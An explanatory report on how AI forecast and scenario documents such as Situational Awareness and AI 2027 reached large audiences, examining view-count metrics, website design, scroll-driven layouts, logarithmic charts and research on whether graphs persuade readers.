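# How design, launch tactics and timing helped AI scenario documents spread

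## The documents and how their reach is counted

A scenario document is a long text about how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop over the coming years, which its authors publish themselves rather than through a book publisher, journal or newspaper. Some are stories that give dates for events and describe them as though they had already happened. Others are essays that argue for a forecast. Researchers who worry about the risks of AI have written such texts for years, mostly for one another, but since 2024 a few of the texts have reached a much larger audience. JD Vance, the US vice president, says he has read one. Another came out on a Sunday in February 2026, and US share prices fell sharply the next day.

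It is surprising that documents in this format spread widely. The shortest of the well-known examples runs to about 5,000 words and the longest to 165 pages, and most had no publisher. Fortune pointed out in a profile of one successful author that many long, dense essays on AI risk circulate every year, and most vanish after a brief debate on specialist forums such as LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Explaining the exceptions requires knowing how many people they reached, which is hard to establish because the published figures measure different things and several come from people who stood to gain from a large number.

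### Six widely discussed documents

The earliest document is *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page monograph that Leopold Aschenbrenner put online in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. Aschenbrenner argued for his forecast by extending the curves that relate an AI model's abilities to the data and computing power behind it. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) was near, that superintelligence would follow, and that a great deal was at stake if the United States fell behind.

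Ten months later, on 3 April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) took the form of a story instead. It runs to tens of thousands of words, begins in mid-2025 and follows an invented company, OpenBrain, to two alternative endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Its central claim is that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. Another nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, built the website.

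Two essays came out within weeks of each other in February 2026. One was "Something Big Is Happening", which Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, posted on the social network X. It is about 5,000 words long, addresses the reader directly and has no plot. Fortune republished it on 11 February. That version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had grasped what the new virus would do. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The week the AI scare turned real*, the lesson for white-collar workers was that they should be afraid.

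The second essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is about 7,000 words long. Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published it on Substack on 22 February. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* credits it to James van Geelen, the firm's chief executive, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. They wrote it as a retrospective from an imagined June 2028, when AI agents have replaced software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers, once-prosperous borrowers are defaulting on their mortgages, and the stock market has dropped 38 percent.

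*Europe 2031* followed in June 2026, written by eight AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. It tells the story of a woman named Caroline who fails to make Europe act in time, and of how the United States and China shut the continent out of the AI race. Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, placed it in the same lineage as *AI 2027* and the Citrini essay, and complained that readers take such stories for predictions even when the writer tells them not to.

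Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published the last document, *AI 2040*, on 9 July. It is a sequel of sorts, which they call a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

| Document | Date | Form | Reported reach | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
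| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Argued forecast | Investors, officials; praise from Ivanka Trump | Fortune |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Dated story | More than 9 million views of the scenario by December 2025 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| "Something Big Is Happening" | February 2026 | Argued forecast | 85 million views on X by 28 February 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" | February 2026 | Story, as a memo from 2028 | 16 million on X | Newsletter and press accounts |
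| *Europe 2031* | June 2026 | Dated story | Members of the European Parliament | Pearl, citing the Guardian |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | Dated story, as a recommendation | 200 likes and 53 comments on the launch post | AI Futures Project's blog |

Only the two February essays have their reach counted in the same unit, and even those counts may not be comparable. Linas wrote in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people read the Citrini essay on X, but X doesn't measure how many different people saw a post or whether they read it. It is also unclear whether the figure covers a single post or the whole discussion.

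### What each count measures

**Views on X.** According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post, including its author, adds a view, whether they see it in the home feed, in a search or on a profile. Someone who sees a post on a computer and again on a phone adds two views, while a copy embedded in another website adds none. In its developer documentation, X defines the same kind of count as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, and warns that it is "not unique".

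The view count on Shumer's 5,000-word essay doesn't measure how many people read it. The feed displays only the opening until somebody taps on it, so a person who scrolls past the first lines and a person who reads to the end each add one view. The difference hardly matters for a joke or a photograph, which people take in as soon as they see the post. When the count stood at 75 million, Malik (2026) guaranteed in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* that very few people had read the whole essay. Malik had started and stopped a dozen times.

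Writers who repeated the view count often treated it as a measure of something else. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated 72 million views with more than a third of X's users, which would be true only if every view came from a different person. By the time the count reached 80 million, Lanos's *Something Big Is Happening* described the views as downloads.

Website analytics software records when a browser loads a page, usually because somebody has followed a link or typed an address, which is more deliberate than scrolling. The software can report visitors, visits or page views, and these counts can differ widely. One person who visits three times and opens four pages each time counts as one visitor, three visits and twelve page views. Some of the traffic is not human. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, warned that AI agents browsing the web had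 made Google Analytics much less reliable in 2025, and guessed that the growth it showed for LessWrong was about twice the real growth.

A visit also doesn't show that someone read the page. Similarweb (2025), which estimates traffic from outside the site, put the average visit to ai-2027.com in October 2025 at 2 minutes 45 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a visitor could read about 700 words in that time, which is only the early part of the story, though the average could include a minority who stayed for an hour. Similarweb also estimated that 49 percent of visits ended after one page. That is little evidence of how much people read, because the site is built around one long text and the figure includes visitors who read a page to the bottom as well as those who left at once.

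**YouTube views** are a somewhat stricter measure. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* describes automatic checks that discard "low-quality playbacks", such as the same video streaming in several tabs, though some advertisements add to the public total. YouTube also estimates unique viewers but does not show the public that figure. The main advantage of video is that the channel's owner can also see how long people watched.

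The audience figure quoted for a podcast often covers only one platform. The AI Futures Project reported that 166,000 people watched its authors' interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the first weeks after *AI 2027* came out, which excludes anyone who listened in an audio app. Figures from audio apps can overstate the audience because they commonly count downloads, including automatic ones that nobody plays.

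**Votes and likes** take a deliberate click and normally an account, so totals are small and come from regular users. On LessWrong, established members' votes also count for more than newcomers'. These totals are decent evidence of how a specialist community received a text, but of little else. The 200 likes in the table are for a blog post announcing *AI 2040* and don't measure traffic on the scenario's own site.

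Most of the evidence for the reach of *Situational Awareness* and *Europe 2031* consists of reports that particular influential people read them. Such reports can matter more than any total if the aim was to reach people with power, but they are selective, because authors and journalists mention the names that impress. They also tend to become more certain as they are repeated. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours wrote in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that Vance "claims to have read" *AI 2027*. By December, Habryka was writing that the vice president had read it. Both statements rest on Vance's word and leave out how much of it he read.

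### Three figures for AI 2027

*AI 2027* has the fullest set of numbers, and three of them are often repeated. The first comes from its authors at the AI Futures Project, whose post *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* put visitors to the page at "almost a million" a few weeks after the launch. The post is a cheerful round-up for supporters, in which the authors also joke about invitations to "something like a million podcasts", so the figure is not an audited count. But they had direct access to the site's statistics, and the figure is modest compared with later claims.

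The second and third figures are Habryka's. In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure published an appeal for donations, in which Habryka wrote that *AI 2027* had "been viewed more than 9 million times", and that secondary articles, videos and posts had reached around 100 million people. Lightcone needed about $2 million to get through the next year and claimed some of the credit for the scenario's success, so Habryka had an incentive to present the audience as large. The same post contains both criticism of *AI 2027*'s timelines and the warning about AI agents in traffic statistics, which is some evidence of candour. However, the warning was about LessWrong's traffic, and Habryka did not apply it to the 9 million figure.

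One of the first two figures counts visitors and the other counts views, so they don't show ninefold growth. If "viewed" means page views and Similarweb's October average of 2.29 pages per visit held all year, the 9 million views came from about 4 million visits and a smaller number of people.

Similarweb's estimates offer a rough, independent check on the total. In its October 2025 ranking, ai-2027.com stood between the website of 80,000 Hours, with an estimated 988,000 visits that month, and that of the research institute Epoch AI, with 410,000. Half a year after its launch, then, the scenario was probably still drawing several hundred thousand visits a month, which is consistent with a total in the millions. It does not follow that *AI 2027* was "read by millions", as Rodriguez and Cox described it in 2026.

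Habryka called the 100 million figure a "best estimate" and showed no calculation. The two most popular YouTube videos about the scenario had about 9 million and 4 million views at the time, so they account for at most 13 percent of it. The rest would have to come from several hundred news stories in more than a dozen languages, smaller videos and social media posts, few of which have public readership figures. Adding up these audiences also counts the same person once for each article or video. The estimate could be right or several times too high. It is best taken as a sign that far more people learned about *AI 2027* through other people's accounts than on its own website, which the video figures alone make likely.

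### Which comparisons the counts allow

About a week after Shumer posted the essay, its count on X stood at 80 million. *AI 2027* took eight months to collect 9 million views. The essay did not necessarily reach nine times as many people, because X counts each time a post appears on a screen, often to someone who didn't seek it out, while the website's figure counts each time a browser opens the page. The essay was opened more often than *AI 2027* only if more than about one in nine displays on X led somebody to open it. A rate of one in fifty would mean 1.6 million openings, and one in five would mean 16 million. X makes detailed statistics for a post available only to the account that owns it, and for only 30 days. The X count includes displays to people who never opened the essay, and it misses people who read it in Fortune.

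It is much safer to compare documents' reach on the same platform, in the same unit and at the same time after posting. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* (2026) recorded 20 million views for Shumer's essay within 24 hours and 65 million after two days. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted a warning about AI on X that passed 150 million views in two days, according to Forlini (2026). X displayed Coxon's post more than twice as often as Shumer's over the same span, whatever share of users read either one. This does not prove that Coxon's post was more persuasive, since X may have changed how it chooses posts for people's feeds between February and September.

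Following a single counter over time is also informative. Shumer's essay had reached 85 million views by the end of the month, and the early figures show that about three quarters of those came in the first two days. Likes can also be compared between posts on the same blog. On the AI Futures Project's blog, the *AI 2040* announcement drew 200 likes, compared with 60 for the next day's follow-up and 145 for Kokotajlo's Senate testimony that autumn, so the announcement did well among the project's existing readers.

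Time spent, where it has been measured, is the closest thing to a common unit across platforms. 80,000 Hours, which made the larger of the two *AI 2027* videos, reported 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours watched by December 2025, or a little under ten minutes per view. For the website, multiplying 9 million by Similarweb's average visit length gives about 410,000 hours if all 9 million were visits, and about 180,000 if they were page views. Similarweb's averages are estimates, and early visitors may have stayed longer than those in October. Even so, the public seems to have spent at least three times as long on this one video as on the website.

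## Interactive websites

People spent more time on the *AI 2027* website than Similarweb's averages suggest. Lightcone Infrastructure counted about 5 million users, 10 million page views and 745,423 hours of engagement there in 2025, up to its December appeal. By that count, people spent about twice as much time watching the most popular video about the scenario as they spent on the website, rather than three times as much. AI agents may account for some of the website's traffic.

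Users spent an average of nine minutes on the site, long enough to read roughly 2,200 words, and four and a half minutes per page view. Pew Research Center (2016) reported an almost identical figure, 270 seconds, for people reading news stories of 5,000 words or more on their phones. That benchmark is old and rough, since *AI 2027* is several times longer than 5,000 words, but it gives no sign that the typical visitor was unusually absorbed. A minority must have stayed much longer. At most about 370,000 people, or 7 percent of users, could have read 30,000 words, which takes two hours at 250 words a minute. The true number is probably well below that, because this limit assumes that these readers accounted for all the time spent on the site. Even a fraction of that number would be a large readership for a technical forecast, and Lightcone believes that its design deserves much of the credit.

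### What a visitor finds

The AI Futures Project gave its scenario its own domain, ai-2027.com, rather than a page on the organisation's website. Anyone who hears the title on a podcast can guess the address, which ought to bring in some readers, though Lightcone's figures are totals for the whole site and don't measure what any one feature contributed. The short name could also mislead. In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the page "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

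Many people first come across the site through a link in someone else's post. When a user pastes a link, X and most messaging apps build a preview card from the title, description and image in the page's code. The *AI 2027* page specifies a wide image, X's large card format and a one-line description, "A research-backed AI scenario forecast." A large picture takes up more of the feed than a line of text, so it probably attracts more clicks. Adding this information is standard practice on the web and takes almost no work, but a link straight to a PDF normally produces no such card.

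At the top of the page, the authors state their main prediction in one sentence. Below it are four boxes headed "What is this?", "How did we write it?", "Why is it valuable?" and "Who are we?". They give the authors' credentials and an endorsement from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and describe the roughly 25 tabletop exercises and 100 reviewers that informed the story. Visitors who have doubts can check all this in a minute or two, or they can skip straight to "Mid 2025". Buttons lead to a PDF, an audio version and a YouTube video, which presumably hold the attention of some people who wouldn't read a long web page. Time spent with the PDF or on YouTube doesn't count towards the site's total.

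The most unusual feature is a panel of forecasts to the right of the story, whose figures change as the reader scrolls. When Kokotajlo announced the scenario on LessWrong, he copied only the first half of the story into his post and told readers that the website was much better because it had a "sliding dashboard". Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the advice there. The panel may keep people reading by showing them something new every few paragraphs, and it is compact enough to fit in a screenshot. The designers also seem to have had screenshots in mind when they printed the site's address beside a graphic comparing the computing power behind GPT-3, GPT-4 and the fictional Agent-1, since anyone who posts a picture of the graphic also posts the address. It is unknown how often people did so.

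One early commenter on a web forum called the scenario good science fiction, and another objected to its reliance on a six-year trend in AI abilities that rested largely on four data points from before 2024. A similar objection to the dashboard panel would be that it is decoration and makes invented numbers look like measurements.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained where the numbers came from in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The team did much of its work on computing power early and used the results more or less directly in the scenario. It prepared the separate forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast superintelligence would follow, somewhat later. By then, moving the story to 2028 or doubling its speed would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. Those forecasts influenced the spacing of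 some milestones, but Lifland described them as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The complaint is therefore unfair to the computing figures but has more force against the dates, because the story's timing was largely set before the research supplements on timing were prepared.

The footnotes and expandable notes let one page serve two audiences. The story has 20 footnotes before it reaches 2026, and longer technical explanations stay folded under a heading until the reader clicks. Someone reading for the plot can ignore them, while a specialist can see that the authors have considered, for example, what it means for AI to make research 50 percent faster. But some of the folded material matters to everyone. "Why our uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026" says that the leap from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses humans at everything,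 which the story places within 2027, could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

Many readers probably never saw that figure. *Visual Narrative Flow* (McKenna, Henry Riche and colleagues, 2017) reports that graphics editors at The New York Times came to favour scrolling because readers did not reach all the material behind tabs, buttons and sliders. This is some of the better evidence about any feature of the site, and it counts against putting important caveats behind a click.

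Near the end, the reader has to choose between the "race" and "slowdown" endings. The choice gives readers something to do and something to argue about afterwards. The share of visitors who reached it would be a good measure of whether the site held their attention, but Lightcone's figures don't include it.

The research supplements sit on separate pages, and their presence suggests rigour even to people who never open them. AI Futures Project's *About Us* adds to this impression. It credits the forecasting firm FutureSearch with independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue, and names dozens of people who reviewed drafts, including well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus. The project also offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. These offers are a good way to find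 mistakes, and they give critics a reason to write about the scenario at length, which would publicise it.

### Lightcone's share of the credit

Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold of Lightcone designed and built the site. The AI Futures Project was short of money at the time, so it paid Lightcone around $100,000, less than the work cost in salaries. Habryka estimated that the whole scenario, including the research and writing, cost roughly $750,000 across the two organisations.

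Habryka thinks Lightcone deserves around 30 percent of the credit for the impact of *AI 2027*, with the other 70 percent going to the AI Futures Project and Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. He argues that the design and brand greatly increased the scenario's reach and that no other team could have done a comparable job. As evidence, he points to the many groups that have since asked Lightcone for similar websites. Those requests show that other authors believe in the design, but like everyone else, they knew only that *AI 2027* had a striking website and a huge audience, not whether one had caused the other.

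Habryka also disclosed that the AI Futures Project estimated Lightcone's share at closer to 15 percent. Each team rated its own contribution more highly than the other did, as people often do when dividing credit for joint work. The two teams worked closely together and could see the same traffic figures, so their twofold disagreement suggests that neither has a good way to measure the effect.

His other example is *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party should change, which Simon Bazelon, Lauren Harper Pope and Liam Kerr released on 27 October 2025. Lightcone had no part in the content but built the website in a week, with about three all-nighters, and charged a market rate. The report received millions of views on social media and coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post, Politico and many other outlets. Habryka guessed that the website had increased the project's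 impact by 60 to 70 percent, because the likely alternative was a link to an embedded PDF reader that would have been miserable to use on a phone.

An increase of 60 to 70 percent would mean that about two-fifths of the report's final impact depended on the website. That seems high for the press coverage, because political reporters routinely read PDFs, and a data-driven attack by Democrats on their own party's strategy would have been news in any format. It is more believable for social media, where most people arrive by phone and leave quickly if a page is hard to read. The authors paid full price for a website at short notice, so they evidently expected it to help. But the figure is a designer's estimate of his own work, published in an appeal for donations, and he offered no traffic data to support it.

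Habryka gave Lightcone a smaller share of the credit, about 7 percent, for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lightcone made the book's website and marketing materials. The low figure is sensible because people can buy and read a book without seeing its website.

The comparison with a PDF also works less well for *AI 2027* than for *Deciding to Win*, because Kokotajlo could have published it as a blog post. He had done that with his previous scenario, in 2021, and it became his most popular post. An ordinary blog post reads well on a phone, is easy to link to and produces a preview card, so it has most of the advantages that Habryka describes. Lightcone added the panel, the fold-out notes, the branding and the general polish. These extras aren't necessary for reaching a large audience, since the two essays of February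 2026 collected tens of millions of views between them as plain text on X and Substack. They could still have helped a much longer and more technical document, and researchers have run experiments on features of this kind.

### Experiments on scroll-driven pages

On a scroll-driven page, charts or panels change as the reader moves down the text, a technique designers often call "scrollytelling". The experiment closest to the layout of *AI 2027* used privacy policies. In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, Méndez and Such (2026) gave 454 adults in the UK the policy of either OpenAI or TikTok in one of five formats. In the scroll-driven version, the full text was on the left, and an animated diagram on the right moved forward with each scroll. Participants then answered eight true-or-false questions, with the policy still available, and rated the experience.

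| Format | Engagement (1–5) | Mental effort (1–5, lower is better) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.25 | 3.47 | 73.6% |
| Scroll-driven page | 2.90 | 2.85 | 75.5% |
| Interactive table | 3.08 | 2.79 | 78.1% |

People clearly preferred the scroll-driven page to plain text, but it did not reliably improve their understanding of the policy or change how trustworthy and transparent they found the company. The interactive table, which was modelled on a food label and had no scrolling story, did about as well on engagement and slightly better on correct answers. It seems that readers welcomed almost any alternative to unbroken legal text, not just a scroll-driven one.

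Other researchers have found a similar pattern. McKenna and colleagues had 240 people online read versions of a data story and rate how engaging they were. Visuals and animated transitions affected the ratings, but it may not have mattered whether the animation followed the reader's scrolling continuously or played in separate steps. In *A Comparative Study of Static, Scrollytelling, and Chatbot Visualization Onboarding Techniques*, Chen, Shete and colleagues (2026) taught 25 designers and design students to read and make two kinds of complex chart. Those who used a scroll-driven tutorial or a scripted chatbot found it more engaging than those who used a static page, but comprehension did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a large difference. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in which people answered questions faster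 after a scroll-driven tutorial than after a video or step-by-step guide, but no more accurately.

It is also doubtful that turning data into a story helps readers remember more of it. Zdanovic, Lembcke and Bogers (2022), in *The Influence of Data Storytelling on the Ability to Recall Information*, showed 94 people three charts, either in a conventional style or with headlines and annotations that told a story. Immediately afterwards, the story group remembered an average of 9.74 facts out of 12 and the other group 9.48. A week later the scores were 8.08 and 7.52. Neither overall difference was statistically significant. The story version did significantly better in the immediate test for one chart, about the cost of a night out in different cities, but the conventional version scored higher for a map of unsolved murders. The charts were static, so the result is more relevant to the storytelling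 in *AI 2027* than to its moving panel.

Fred Hohman, co-author of a 2020 review of interactive articles, takes a more favourable view. He told Storybench, a site about digital journalism, that interactive techniques give a "moderate boost" to how much people retain. The review draws on research from education and computing as well as journalism, so the benefit could well occur in classroom exercises, where students have to manipulate something to learn it, but not when people merely scroll past a chart.

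Whether people stay on the page matters more to a document's spread than whether they pass a test. Most of the experiments are little help on this because their participants had agreed to take part and in many cases were paid. Someone who follows a link from X can close the page after five seconds, but Méndez and Such made their participants spend at least 90 seconds with the policy before they could continue.

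Boy and colleagues (2015), in *Storytelling in Information Visualizations*, came closer to real conditions. They ran three field experiments on a popular news and opinion site and a gallery of data graphics, where ordinary visitors came across interactive charts with or without an introductory story. The researchers expected the story to draw people in, but judging by clicks, mouse movements over the charts and time on the page, it did not seem to make visitors explore any more. This shows that a feature can appeal to designers without changing how real visitors behave. It doesn't show that Lightcone's panel failed, because that panel accompanies a long narrative rather than introducing a chart.

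Publishers report better results. Mail Online, the website of the British tabloid, began publishing scroll-driven "Deep Dive" stories in 2024 and had made about 30 by the following summer. One, a scenario document of a sort, described what would happen if Russia attacked Britain and the United States with nuclear weapons. The Fix's *Deep Dive stories* (2025), based on an interview with the newspaper's director of visual storytelling, credits the format with raising both views and time spent. The newspaper has the traffic data to measure such an increase, but the format may not have caused it. A story about nuclear war will attract readers in almost any format, and editors tend to save their most elaborate designs for subjects they already expect to do well.

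## Charts, precise numbers and dated milestones

Many people who come across a long document online see only the part that fits into someone else's post, slide or news story, such as a chart or a date. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* each included a graph with a line climbing towards 2027, which people could share, believe or attack without reading the surrounding text.

### Straight lines and schoolchildren

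The best-known chart appears near the start of *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Aschenbrenner's monograph *Situational Awareness*. It plots effective compute by year. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold on the same hardware.

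The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the total by ten. Aschenbrenner calls these steps OOMs, short for orders of magnitude. Steady exponential growth looks like a straight line on this axis, but on an ordinary one it would look almost flat for years and then rise steeply.

A second, informal scale compares the models to children. It matches GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high schooler. The line continues to 2027, where the label is an automated AI researcher or engineer, with a question mark.

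GPT-4's training took roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2's, and Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms had contributed another factor of 10 to 100, for a combined increase of 30,000 to a million times. He expected a further increase of about 100,000 times by the end of 2027, within the same range. If the last increase took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high schooler, another of similar size ought to produce something like an expert.

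A viewer can follow the chart in a few seconds without knowing what an algorithm is. Most people don't know what effective compute means, but they know roughly how a four-year-old differs from a seventeen-year-old and can guess what comes after high school, so they reach the conclusion before reading the argument for it.

The link between the chart's two scales is its weak point. The compute figures come from public estimates, many of them by Epoch AI, while the school levels are Aschenbrenner's own judgement. The line is straight because compute grew at a steady rate, which doesn't show that ability rises one school level at a time. Aschenbrenner admits in the chapter that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", and he warns in the caption that the chart leaves out "unhobbling", his word for gains from giving models tools and better ways of working. His combined estimate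 for growth in computing power and algorithms after GPT-4 also ranges from a thousandfold to a millionfold. Someone who sees only the chart may miss these limitations.

Many people probably saw the chart without opening the monograph, though how many is unknown. Aschenbrenner posted it on X when the monograph came out, along with the chapter's most quotable claim, that expecting AGI by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Critics then reproduced the chart to attack it. Even insiders described the argument in the chart's terms. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and friend of Aschenbrenner's, told Fortune that the future looked wild if you believed the trend line would continue. An AI governance expert said in the same article that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies, and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was to package them.

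A less famous chart in the chapter addresses the objection that trends don't last. It shows what professional forecasters predicted in August 2021 about AI's score on a set of difficult high-school mathematics problems. A red star marks the actual result the following June, which was above the top of the forecasters' range. Aschenbrenner chose this single example, but it gives doubtful readers a reason to trust the trend line over the experts.

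### The graph of task lengths

The graph most closely associated with *AI 2027* uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. A model with an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds on four out of five tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

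On the *AI 2027* graph, the horizontal axis is again the date and the vertical axis is the time horizon, on a logarithmic scale from seconds to years. Dots show past models, and a curve passes near them and bends upwards. By March 2027, when AI fully automates coding in the story, the curve reaches tasks that would take a person years. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon gets 15 percent easier than the one before.

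That percentage matters a great deal. Suppose the time horizon is 15 minutes in April 2025 and a year-long task means 2,000 hours of work. Reaching a one-year horizon then takes 13 doublings, and the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Assumption about doublings | AI can do a year-long task by |
|---|---|
| Every 7 months, the trend METR found for 2019–2024 | November 2032 |
| Every 4.5 months | February 2030 |
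| 4.5 months at first, then each 10% shorter | January 2028 |
| 4.5 months at first, then each 15% shorter | June 2027 |

The last two curves reach any task length in under four years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). At 15 percent, they take 30 months.

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who uses the pseudonym titotal (2025), asked whether the AI 2027 team had been circulating a "false graph". Some of the complaints were about details. The graph on the website put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve look like a better fit. The caption gave a figure of 15 percent, while the team's forecasting model used 10 percent.

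The main objection was that the forecasting model had not produced the curve. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only supposed to give a rough sense of the model. Yet Alexander had called a version of the graph *AI 2027*'s prediction, and both he and Kokotajlo had pointed out that newly released AI models landed on the line. People would naturally take a good fit as evidence for the forecast, when it supported only a separately drawn curve.

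Lifland replied within five hours, also speaking for Kokotajlo. He agreed that the graph did not closely represent the model, apologised, and awarded titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes. In December, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explained that Lifland had intended to replace the curve with one from the model but ran out of time before the launch. By then the team had also found a bug in the graph's code, which meant that the published curve did not match its caption.

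AI Futures Project still thought that titotal had exaggerated the problem, because it had never presented the graph as output from the forecasting model, and most people who saw the graph on X would have read it as the path of AI progress in the story, as intended. The published curve was also higher in 2025 than a typical run of the forecasting model that reached automated coding in March 2027. The new AI models would have looked further ahead of schedule against the typical run, so the project argued that it had understated its case.

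This fairly answers the suspicion that the graph was rigged to flatter the forecast, but it doesn't fully defend how the authors promoted it. Kokotajlo had said that the new data seemed consistent with the scenario's "controversial superexponential prediction", while adding that it was far too early to call. The December reply concedes that the data were mostly evidence about how fast the time horizon was doubling, and showed little about whether the doublings were speeding up, which was the controversial part.

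More data points would not necessarily have helped, because titotal showed that two curves could fit METR's data almost equally well and still give completely different forecasts. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a time horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never. The project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on its own blog. A graph with one line is easier to remember and share than one with six, but it hides the choice of curve, which matters most.

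### Experiments on persuasion

titotal also worried that casual readers would see all the data and graphs and assume that the forecast was rigorous. Researchers have tested a version of this idea, that a graph can make a claim more believable simply by looking scientific.

The best-known result comes from *Blinded with Science* (Tal and Wansink, 2016). In its first experiment, 61 people read about a drug that was supposed to prevent colds, and some also saw a simple graph that repeated information from the text. About 97 percent of those who saw the graph believed the drug worked, compared with 68 percent of the others. That gap of 29 percentage points is large for such a small change, but with only about 30 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 47 points.

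*Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018) reports four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms, none of which reproduced the effect. Text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The graph may have very slightly improved people's understanding of how well the drug worked. These four failures outweigh the one small success. The original is also open to doubt because Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers.

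The graphs in these experiments were deliberately pointless, whereas the AI charts contain a lot of information that would be tedious to put into a sentence. *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization* (Pandey et al., 2014) is more relevant because it compared charts with tables of the same figures. Charts tended to change more minds among people who didn't already have a strong opinion, while tables did better with people who strongly disagreed. Most people new to AI forecasting probably don't have a strong opinion about it yet.

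People who share a chart may not understand it. *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 Americans saw a graph of COVID-19 deaths. When the graph had an ordinary axis, 84 percent answered a basic question about it correctly, compared with 41 percent when the axis was logarithmic. Both of the famous AI charts have logarithmic axes, so many people who shared them may have been responding to the rising line and the labels, with little idea of the quantities. Others may have shared them because they found them alarming or ridiculous.

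### Months, numbers and bets

On the front page of *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and promised to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. The story's headings are dated, beginning with "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents" and "Late 2025: The World's Most Expensive AI". A journalist or podcast host can therefore repeat a prediction, such as that AI will fully automate coding in March 2027, in one sentence without explaining the theory behind it.

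Precise numbers also give critics something more definite to dispute than a vague prediction like "limited public concern". In the scenario, only 4 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought this underestimated how angry people would be about AI that could hack on its own. AI Futures Project stood by the number and pointed out that climate change had scored 1 percent the month before.

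The project also invited sceptics to bet. Diego Basch staked $100, at even odds, that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. A panel will decide in April 2028, and Kulveit will either win $100 or lose $800. Each bet led to a blog item when it was made and will give people a reason to return to the scenario when it is settled.

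Passing dates have the same effect without any money at stake. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", also had a year in its title, and Alexander began Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* by comparing the older scenario's dates with what had happened since. The old blog post helped promote the new scenario because it was specific enough to check. Aschenbrenner's forecasts also got renewed attention almost two years after publication, when Dubach (2026) went through them one by one in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. He thought that anyone who followed the chip industry closely could have worked out most of the technical predictions, and that the new element was a dated story in which they all built on one another.

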